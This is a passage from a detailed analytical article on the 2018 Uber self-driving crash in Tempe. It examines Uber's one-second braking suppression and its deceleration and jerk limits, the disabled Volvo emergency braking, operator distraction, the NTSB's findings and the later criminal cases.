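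The software did not count "other" objects as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path, which stopped the car from reacting to every unidentified object beside the road. The log records the software's classifications and predictions but not the settings that produced them, so it does not show whether Uber's tuning contributed to the wrong labels. The NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's motion against Volvo's recorders, but it could not check the classifications this way because those recorders did not store them.

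Some people doubted the claim from the start. Brad Templeton's *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (2018) argued that a filter might reasonably discard a faint object detected by only one sensor. But a person walking steadily across the road should show up in all the sensors, and more clearly as the car gets closer. Templeton thought the software had more likely classed her as something it could ignore, like a bird or a blowing bag, but the log does not support that either.

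The right fix depends on whether the claim is true. If the software had rated Herzberg a probable hazard and a high threshold had blocked the reaction, lowering the threshold would have made the car brake. But an object predicted to stay in the next lane gets a danger score close to zero, however accurately the sensors measure its position. A threshold low enough to brake for it would also make the car brake for much of the ordinary traffic in that lane. The prediction itself had to change, and after the crash Uber altered the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. The claim is closer to the truth about the last 1.2 seconds, when a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms did hold back the brakes.

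## The one-second delay and the limits on braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software calculated for the first time that the car was about to hit Herzberg. It then switched to a separate set of rules for emergencies, which restricted braking in three independent ways. They delayed braking for one second, limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, and ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe without preventing it.

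### The emergency rules step by step

Uber set two limits on automated braking. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, although the Tempe police determined that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. Jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, could not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum of 7 m/s².

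An emergency was any situation in which the car would have to exceed one of these limits to prevent a collision. The NTSB describes the logic, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Calculate the braking needed to prevent the predicted collision. If it is within both limits, change speed or course in the normal way.
2. If it exceeds either limit, start "action suppression": withhold braking for one second. Meanwhile, check whether the hazard is real and look for another path. The operator can take over during this second but gets no alert.
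3. If the hazard is still there after one second and the operator has not taken over, calculate whether braking within the limits would prevent the collision. If so, brake, up to the limits.
4. If not, sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Do not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

The software used the same limits to declare an emergency and, a second later, to decide whether to brake hard, which made hard braking very unlikely. At 43 mph, a car needs about 40 metres to stop within both limits, so a stationary obstacle 35 metres ahead is an emergency. After a second of suppression, the obstacle is only about 16 metres ahead, and the car has even less room to stop within the limits. The car could then brake hard only if the situation had eased, for instance because the obstacle had moved or the software had corrected a mistake about its position. If the hazard was real and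 nothing changed, the rules always led to an alert and a gradual slowdown.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform needless extreme manoeuvres. The risk of being hit from behind may be one reason to worry about sudden braking. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking.

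Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the vehicle operator, who was supposed to intervene only if a collision was imminent and not when the software had made a mistake. The operator had to judge this without help, because the car gave no sign that it had detected an emergency or was withholding the brakes.

### The last 1.2 seconds

When action suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was a little over 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but within what the car could do.

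About a second before impact, the operator looked up from her phone. The car was still slowing for its planned right turn. It covered almost 19 metres during the one-second suppression period, and its speed had dropped to 40.5 mph by the end. After that second of checking, the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle in the car's path.

With 0.2 seconds and about 3.5 metres left, the software calculated that it still could not prevent the collision within its limits. It sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the ADS. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

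The operator steered only 0.18 seconds after the alert, so she was probably reacting to what she had seen when she looked up rather than to the alert. A slight communication delay in the system prevented the NTSB from determining whether the gradual slowdown had started before she took over. The car lost speed faster in those last moments than during the suppression period, which would fit with the slowdown having begun.

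### What immediate braking could have achieved

A simplified calculation shows what the car could have done if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. It assumes an initial speed of 43.2 mph (19.3 metres a second), a distance of 22.3 metres, and brakes that respond instantly to the computer.

With constant deceleration, the speed at impact follows from

v² = u² − 2ad

where u is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. At 7 m/s², this gives an impact at about 18 mph.

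With a jerk limit of j, braking builds up gradually. After t seconds, the car has slowed by jt²/2 and travelled ut − jt³/6 metres, where u is its initial speed. These formulas apply until the deceleration reaches 7 m/s², where it stays. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the build-up takes 0.35 seconds and the car hits Herzberg at about 23 mph. At the original limit of 5 m/s³, the car hits her after 1.23 seconds at about 35 mph, before braking has reached its maximum.

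*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates a pedestrian's risk of death at 10 percent for an impact at 31 mph, 25 percent at 37 mph and 50 percent at 42 mph. Monfort and Mueller analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over, and adjusted for the fact that their databases contained too many severe cases. The risks in the table below come from a curve fitted to their published figures.

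| Braking | Impact speed | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph | about 34% |
| Immediate, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph | about 18% |
| Immediate, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph | about 2% |
| Immediate and constant at 7 m/s² | about 18 mph | about 1% |

These risks are averages over many people and vehicles. The Volvo was an SUV, and Monfort and Mueller found that taller front ends made serious injuries more likely. The estimated risk of death also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the same study, puts the chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, at 46 percent even in a 20 mph impact.

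The calculation also leaves out the car's slowing for the turn, which had already reached about 1 m/s². Starting the braking from that deceleration instead of from zero lowers the impact speed from 35 to about 31 mph with Uber's original jerk limit and from 23 to about 22 mph with the later one. But real brakes take a moment to respond, which would raise all the impact speeds.

Braking would also have given Herzberg more time to cross. At a constant 7 m/s², the car would have reached her path about 0.4 seconds later, enough time for her to walk about another 0.7 metres. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, which she was walking towards, so the car might have hit her only with its edge or missed her altogether. With Uber's original jerk limit, she would have gained about 0.03 seconds, or five centimetres.

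An outside estimate from 2018 comes close to these results. In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, said the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds that investigators then believed it had. That corresponds to braking at about 6.5 m/s². But because braking would have delayed the car's arrival, it would still have been almost five metres short of Herzberg after 1.3 seconds. If it had kept braking at the same rate, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. Humphreys's figure therefore understates how much constant braking could have slowed the car before impact, but it does not allow for the jerk limit.

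### Why removing the delay alone would have changed little

Without the one-second delay, the software would still have been unable to prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it would have sounded the alert and started the gradual slowdown 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB does not say how strong that slowdown would have been, but it was not emergency braking. The earlier alert might have made the operator look up sooner, but by about 0.2 seconds at most, because she looked up about a second before impact anyway.

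If Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften a crash, the jerk limit would still have kept the braking force from building up in time. This is the 35 mph case in the table. Reducing the speed to 23 mph would have required a higher jerk limit as well.

Changing either of the other rules alone would have done no better. If Uber had allowed braking to make a crash less severe but kept the delay and the jerk limit, the car would have started braking 0.2 seconds before impact and lost about 0.2 mph. Raising only the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ would not have made the car brake hard, because it would still have needed about 30 metres to stop, too far to avoid the crash.

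The delay would have mattered more if the software had recognised the hazard slightly earlier. Suppose a car travelling at 43 mph is 35 metres from the stationary obstacle and is allowed to brake to soften a crash. If it brakes at once within Uber's original limits, it hits the obstacle at about 18 mph. If it waits a second before braking, the impact speed is about 39 mph.

### Was the delay reasonable?

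The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a developmental system is bound to make errors. It objected to combining this delay with a rule against braking just to make a crash less severe, because the combination reduced the layers of protection around a system that Uber expected to fail sometimes.

However, the delay lasted one second regardless of how much time was left before impact. Waiting one second to check a doubtful detection may do little harm when four seconds remain, but in Tempe it used up five-sixths of the remaining time. A better rule would weigh the value of more evidence against the loss of braking distance, and would wait less as the obstacle got closer.

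*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on how automated vehicles should trade accuracy against speed, uses the Tempe crash as an example. It argues that the sensors gave conflicting information about whether there was a pedestrian and that the car did not resolve the conflict in time to brake. This describes the earlier confusion about Herzberg's classification better than it describes the last second. Once suppression began, the software consistently placed her in the car's path, but its rules still required a one-second delay.

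The delay was also poorly designed for its other purpose, giving the operator time to take over, because the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. An attentive operator might still see the pedestrian, but would have no reason to think that the car was delaying its braking. An alert at the start of the delay, even a false one, would have done much less harm than false braking.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that the arrangement seems to have made operators more likely to be liable for crashes they could not really be held responsible for, since a person relying on automation may not react in time when the software hands over at the last moment. In Tempe, the handover came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. But the operator already had a duty to watch the road before the alert, and she could have seen Herzberg several seconds earlier.

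Uber could also have let the car brake moderately while it checked. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) tested this kind of staged response in simulations of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Its prototype algorithms braked at 4 m/s² when the danger was moderately close and at 9 m/s² when it was closer. If the Uber car had braked at 4 m/s² during the one-second delay and at 7 m/s² afterwards, it would have hit Herzberg at about 29 mph, by a calculation that ignores the jerk limit. With this approach, a false alarm would cause a noticeable slowdown but not an emergency stop.

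### Were the limits on force reasonable?

The limit of 7 m/s² is easier to defend than the limit on jerk. It allowed about three-quarters of the braking the car could achieve on that road, and it made false alarms less violent for the people in the car and the traffic behind. But the car had only 22 metres in which to stop. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 21 metres under full braking and more than 26 at 7 m/s².

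The jerk limit made a much larger difference in the calculation, raising the impact speed from 18 to 35 mph. It was closer to a comfort setting than an emergency one. According to *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025), the international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, limits deceleration to 3.5 m/s² and the jerk when slowing to 2.5 m/s³. Uber's limits were exactly twice these values. But cruise control can brake gently because it normally starts early, whereas emergency braking often has to take effect within about a second.

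*Vision Zero* recommends combining a jerk limit with earlier braking, but Uber's car limited jerk and delayed braking. Even with its limits on jerk and deceleration, the car could have stopped before reaching Herzberg if it had started braking about 41 metres away, a little more than two seconds before impact. But at that point the software was predicting that she would continue along the next lane.

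After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and removed the delay. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show what would have happened at 45 mph.

### Was it reasonable not to brake just to soften a crash?

This is the hardest of Uber's choices to justify, because its rule did not account for the benefit of braking when a crash was unavoidable. The force of a collision depends heavily on speed, so braking can save a life without preventing the crash. In the calculation, the car still hits Herzberg, but reducing its impact speed from 39 to 23 mph lowers the average risk of death from about a third to about 2 percent.

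Concern about false alarms is also a weak reason for the rule, which applied only after the software had spent a second checking and found that the hazard was still there. A momentary false detection would probably have disappeared by then, so the remaining hazards were more likely to be real than those that had started the delay, and they were also closer. This made the case for braking stronger, except when the car was so close that braking could achieve almost nothing.

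An obstacle that suddenly appears a few metres ahead may be a sensor error, since the car would normally have detected a real one earlier. That could justify a higher threshold for braking when an object has no tracking history, but not withholding braking in every crash the car cannot avoid, including those with an object it has tracked for more than five seconds.

Other designers have chosen to brake even when a crash is unavoidable. One of the algorithms in *Safety benefit assessment* first tries to avoid the collision by braking or steering. If neither can prevent it, the algorithm brakes to reduce the impact speed as much as possible. The factory-fitted Volvo emergency brake, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, was also designed to make crashes it could not prevent less severe.

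In its formal finding, the NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable. The finding was not about the one-second delay. In Tempe, the rule did little additional harm because only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay. The NTSB was assessing the risk across all of Uber's testing, where other emergencies could have left more time to brake.

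### From "not enabled" to a one-second delay

The first official account of the emergency braking, NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, did not mention action suppression. It said that Uber did not enable emergency braking manoeuvres while the computer was driving, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report, adopted in November 2019, instead described a system that could brake in an emergency, but only under restrictive conditions.

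| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Software determines that it needs emergency braking | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Definition of emergency braking | More than 6.5 m/s² | More than 7 m/s² of braking or 5 m/s³ of jerk |
| Emergency braking under computer control | Not enabled | Withheld for one second, then allowed only if it would prevent the crash |
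| Alert to the operator | System not designed to give one | None during the delay; one afterwards if the crash is unavoidable |

The preliminary report was subject to change, and the final report is the better guide to how the software worked. But the preliminary wording was close to right in practice, because under either account the car would not brake hard for a real hazard that did not ease during the delay.

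News reports simplified the preliminary version further. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the car did not stop because the system for braking automatically in dangerous situations "had been disabled". That phrase could refer to either Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had in fact switched off, or Uber's own emergency logic. The UT Radionavigation Lab page confused the two when it stated that the Volvo system, rather than Uber's software, had determined the need to brake 1.3 seconds before impact.

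The simpler account still appears in work published after the final report. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, lists disabled emergency braking among the causes of the crash. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states that Uber had disabled its self-driving system's emergency braking to avoid clashes with human intervention. Neither mentions the delay or the force limits in its account of the crash, so a reader could conclude that Uber only needed to switch emergency braking on. With the original jerk limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph.

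Even accounts that describe action suppression can get the timing of the alert wrong. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system suppressed braking for a second "while simultaneously alerting" the operator. According to the final report, the alert came only when that second was over.

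## The backups that were switched off or not watching

Uber's software suppressed emergency braking, so stopping the car depended on two backups: Volvo's built-in collision-avoidance systems and the operator in the driver's seat. In Tempe, the Volvo systems were off and the operator was looking down.

### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The 2017 XC90 came with Volvo's City Safety package, which includes forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) and can detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. City Safety worked normally when a person drove Uber's test cars, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated driving system (ADS) took over, an arrangement Volvo had made possible.

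Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for switching off City Safety, Volvo's automatic braking system, while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also wasn't designed to choose between competing commands, such as hard braking from City Safety and a gentle slowdown from Uber's software. According to Streetsblog (2019), Uber officials also told reporters that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not build its system on top of Volvo's automatic braking at the time.

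False alarms were Uber's reason for action suppression, the one-second delay in its own software, not for disabling Volvo's AEB, but some press coverage confused the two. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's AEB to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". In the NTSB's preliminary report, that was Uber's reason for not letting its own software brake in an emergency. Raj Rajkumar, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, came closer to the actual reason in an interview with KJZZ (2018) published the same day. He thought Uber had probably shut off the Volvo system to keep the two sets of software from interfering with each other.

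The two problems had different remedies. Removing the one-second delay meant risking more false alarms. To keep City Safety running, Uber had to move its radars to another frequency and agree with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. Uber had done both by December 2018, nine months after the crash, so the obstacle was engineering work that it had not done when it began testing on public roads.

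No federal standard required forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking, so Uber violated none by switching them off. The NTSB objected that Uber had not fully replaced their capabilities, because its own software's emergency braking was more restricted.

### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo ran a simulation for the investigators with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, using different speeds and crossing angles based on the video from the car's forward-facing cameras. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. City Safety detected that she was on a collision path when the car was 50 metres away. It sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit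 her at less than 10 mph.

The braking in the simulation started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but starting that much earlier would have slowed the car much more. By the same simplified calculation as before, constant braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the car's speed to about 18 mph if it began 1.2 seconds before impact, and to about 8 mph if it began 1.4 seconds before. With the earlier start, the car would also have arrived almost 0.9 seconds later, enough time for Herzberg to walk another metre and a half. Volvo's results are therefore plausible if City Safety would have recognised her as early as it did in the simulation.

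The main uncertainty is how well the sensors would have worked, because the simulation assumed that they worked ideally. In the simulation, City Safety recognised Elaine Herzberg half a second before she becomes visible in the recording from Uber's forward camera, though Volvo's camera may have worked better in the dark. The simulation also modelled a standard Volvo, without Uber's radars transmitting on the same frequencies. If Uber had left City Safety on in March 2018, interference from those radars might have made it less reliable than in the simulation.

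Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car was going almost 45 mph when the warning was due and between 43 and 44 mph when the braking was due. Slowing from there to less than 10 mph would exceed the 28 mph limit. The NTSB does not explain how the simulation treated these limits. Volvo also had a commercial interest in the result.

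Tests with real cars partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a 2017 XC90 travelling at the same speed as the Uber car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB's summary does not give the number of runs, the impact speeds or the lighting. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP had tested a different model with the same generation of the technology, the 2017 Volvo S90, which avoided an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The car in Tempe was travelling noticeably faster than that.

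The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reported this as a conclusion that the Volvo system would "probably" have prevented the death. The NTSB did not make that claim, though it may well be true, since even the three collisions in the simulation were at speeds pedestrians usually survive. The NTSB also did not report how often City Safety braked for nothing, so the tests do not show that Volvo had found a better balance between false alarms and missed hazards.

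The warning might have helped even without the automatic braking. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully by 1.1 seconds before impact, so a warning at 2.5 seconds would have given her 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. On the night of the crash, she started to steer about a second after looking up.

### One operator, looking down

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave both jobs to the driver, so it could run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as a tagger and switched to working alone in October 2017. She had completed the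 test route 73 times with the software driving.

Investigators used video from inside the car to measure where the operator was looking. The car was on public roads for 39 minutes before the crash and moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 percent of the moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

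Her account of what she was looking at differs from the NTSB's. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The video shows her placing a phone at the bottom of the console before the drive, and the streaming service's records show that her account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee.

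If the lawyers are right, the operator was distracted partly by work, and Uber bears more of the responsibility. Her eyes were off the road in either case, so the reason for her distraction made no difference to Herzberg's safety.

An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the road much better lit than it looks in the dashcam footage, where it is almost black. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague dressed in similar dark clothes and holding a bicycle, and could see her from 637 feet (about 194 metres). She was easier to spot than Herzberg, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there. But nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was within about 107 metres of her.

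The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure is measured from the point where the road straightened after a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane.

Both figures look about a second too low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop from the time it had left at full speed. But full braking could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact, which gives the driver roughly 2.8 to 4.5 seconds.

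### How often nobody would have braked

If the defences against a crash fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. When Uber's software could not resolve an emergency within its braking limits, the operator was the only defence left. If she was looking away 34 percent of the time, there would have been no defence in about a third of such emergencies.

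The table shows what other backups could have added if a second operator also looked away 34 percent of the time and an AEB system worked in half of emergencies. The AEB figure is deliberately modest.

| Defences when the software does not brake | Share of emergencies with no defence |
|---|---|
| One operator | 34% |
| One operator and AEB | 17% |
| Two operators | 12% |
| Two operators and AEB | 6% |

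These numbers are rough because they come from one operator on one trip and assume that emergencies are equally likely whether or not she is looking at the road. If operators look down mostly on quiet stretches where little can go wrong, a third is too high. Her longest look down was on the stretch where the crash later happened, which gives little support for that idea. A brief glance may also do no harm, because many hazards take several seconds to develop. But an operator who has just looked up needs a moment to understand the scene, and people can miss things they are looking straight at.

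The estimate for two operators may be too high or too low. The person in the passenger seat could not brake, would have needed time to warn the driver, and would have been busy with the laptop for part of the trip. But a driver would find it harder to spend a third of the drive looking at a phone with a colleague in the next seat, and the NTSB described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's duties as well as another pair of eyes.

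A deeper problem with assuming independence is that one defence can weaken another. An operator watches less closely when the software drives well, and so is less likely to notice when it fails.

### Why people stop watching reliable automation

Psychologists call this **automation complacency**: a person supervising an automated system monitors it less than the task requires, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, simulated industrial plants, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. In the research the NTSB reviews, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail rarely. After weeks of watching a machine work perfectly, a supervisor has learned that watching makes no difference, and is less alert than one who has to correct the machine every few minutes.

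The NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two earlier crashes in which the driver was using driver assistance, one in Florida in 2016 and one in California in 2018.

Complacency may not fully explain the operator's behaviour. Her show started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not drift into distraction that evening after watching the software drive well. The NTSB called her longest look down a clear example of deliberate distraction, and company rules forbade using a phone while operating the car. But deciding to look at a phone is easier after 73 trips on which looking away had no consequences. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, cited those trips to explain why anyone would do this. He also saw complacency in Uber's managers, who had removed the second operator partly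 because testing was going well.

Relying on a human as the remedy for false alarms is risky. Suppressing hard braking spared the operator some of the needless stops that would have reminded her how often the software made mistakes. Frequent false alarms would have been a poor way to keep her attentive, since they also teach people to hesitate. A more direct remedy is to check whether the operator is watching. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and brought back the second operator.

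### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her personal phone. It found that weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency at Uber contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

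The NTSB lists the limits on braking and the deactivation of City Safety in its separate findings, not in this statement, and says both increased the risks of testing on public roads. The ranking reflects the fact that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash despite every flaw in the software, but better software could probably have prevented it too, even with an inattentive operator. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, put more weight on the company than the ranking suggests. Heavy Duty Trucking's *NTSB Wants Tighter Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Tests* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

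The finding about Herzberg is also less certain than the rest. Her blood contained a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicates impairment, and she could have seen the car's headlights from about 107 metres away. But the NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down for her.

### The criminal cases

Before the NTSB had finished its investigation, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no reasons.

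The letter dealt only with the company and left open charges against its managers or employees. It recommended that an expert analyse the crash video to establish what the operator would or should have seen. In WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, warned against reading the letter as a verdict on Uber's conduct. Herzberg's family had settled privately with Uber about two weeks after the crash. Her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe, saying it had designed the brick paving on the median for people to cross there.

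On 27 August 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty that September, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

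At the sentencing, NHPR reported, the prosecutor said Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury considered how much Uber's decisions about braking and staffing had contributed to the death.

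## Why Uber held back its brakes and who checked the decision

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms. Some of its employees told reporters that there was also pressure to make the ride smoother before a demonstration for the new chief executive. The documents made public support the safety reason more directly than the comfort one. Uber had no safety department to check the decision, and no regulator required the company to explain it.

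### A target for ride comfort

In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation of the Advanced Technologies Group, the Uber unit that built the self-driving cars. Its reporters spoke to seven unnamed current and former employees and saw internal emails, meeting notes and other documents.

By these accounts, the unit's leaders feared in late 2017 that Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, might shut down the programme because it was expensive and lagged behind its competitors. They planned to take him on a ride around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year.

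In November 2017, a member of the product team sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. One developer called this "an awfully high bar to meet" with such immature software. Engineers could easily make the ride smoother by having the car react to fewer of the things it detected, but some of the things it ignored would be real.

A passenger feels every needless stop but may never learn of a hazard the software missed. As Brad Templeton pointed out on 4brad, an executive on a demonstration ride would not notice the operator stepping in for the software unless it happened too often. A team that has to impress such a passenger therefore has a stronger reason to reduce false alarms than to reduce misses.

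Employees said false alarms were a real problem, and several said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for physical obstacles. One engineer said it classified the shadows as moving objects, and the car would stop or call for remote assistance. The problem came up in meetings for weeks, until the head of software angrily demanded a fix. An Uber spokesperson denied that the cars stopped for shadows, saying they stopped for actual branches in the road. If the employees are right, a one-second delay was a poor way to filter out these errors, because the shadow would still be there a second later.

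### The engineers' email

Two days after the product document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that such manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later, they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

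This was probably the origin of action suppression, although the accounts differ. Business Insider describes a ban on hard braking, while the NTSB found that the software could still brake hard after one second if that would prevent the crash. Uber may have changed the rule again before March 2018, or the employees may have simplified it when they described it. The NTSB does not say when Uber introduced the delay.

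The engineers held back the brakes because most emergency stops by such error-prone software would have been unnecessary, and each would have risked a rear-end collision.

Whether suppression was the safer choice depended on how often the software was wrong and how often the operator was watching. Suppose one emergency stop in 760 leads to a crash, the rough figure for hard braking in Cruise's robotaxis. Suppose also that the operator is looking away in 34 percent of real emergencies, the share of the Tempe trip that Uber's operator spent looking down. If each of those emergencies ends in a crash that braking would have prevented, suppression reduces crashes only when the software raises more than about 260 false alarms for every real emergency. If operators look away just 5 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 38 false alarms.

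This calculation gives a crash that dents a bumper the same weight as one that kills a pedestrian. Giving the death more weight raises both numbers. Neither the NTSB nor Business Insider reports how often Uber's software raised false emergencies, so the actual balance is unknown. The engineers could not have known it either without measuring how attentive the operators were.

They also assumed in their email that an operator might not take over in time when the car braked unnecessarily, yet their plan worked only if the operator took over in time when the hazard was real. There is some justification for this, since a needless stop begins without warning, whereas an attentive person can often see a real hazard several seconds ahead. But the plan made no provision for an operator who was not looking, and Uber had begun moving to a single operator per car only a month or two earlier.

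### Comfort or safety?

The order of events makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the comfort target influenced the engineers. Two days is a short time to design a change to emergency braking, so they may have been working on it already. The published part of the email does not mention comfort. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride, but this describes a likely effect of the change, not the reason for it.

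Some insiders believed that the unit's leaders wanted to make the car look more advanced than it was, but an engineer who had worked closely with the head of the unit blamed poor communication, saying that one team would not know that another had disabled a feature. If teams communicated that poorly, two related messages in one week could easily be a coincidence.

Business Insider's first article said the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by a wish to please the boss. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a short follow-up by Matousek and Bort for the same outlet, dropped the "may" without adding new evidence. The link to Khosrowshahi is also less direct than it looks, because the limit of one bad experience applied to the year-end demonstration, not the ride planned for April.

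Restoring some of the swerving fits neither motive especially well, because a hard swerve is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for nearby traffic. Uber's decision to stop carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, reported by the NTSB, is stronger evidence. After that, suppression had little value for comfort except in the planned demonstrations.

The motive matters because it affects which harms should count in the decision. A collision from behind harms people on the road, so the risk of one is a proper reason to raise the threshold for braking. An embarrassing demonstration mainly harms the managers whose project is at stake, while a missed hazard can harm a pedestrian.

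### The report that tuning "went too far"

Six months before Business Insider's investigation, the news site The Information reported that Uber executives blamed the crash on the company's software tuning. According to the passage reproduced in Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash*, the executives believed Uber had set the system to react less to harmless objects, such as a plastic bag floating over the road, and one person said the tuning "went too far".

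The Information relied on two unnamed sources who had been briefed on the matter. The passage is a second-hand account of what executives believed, published seven weeks after the crash and long before the NTSB finished its investigation. Meyer made the sourcing sound stronger by writing that the executives themselves had spoken to The Information. Uber responded by announcing a safety review, with former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart as an adviser.

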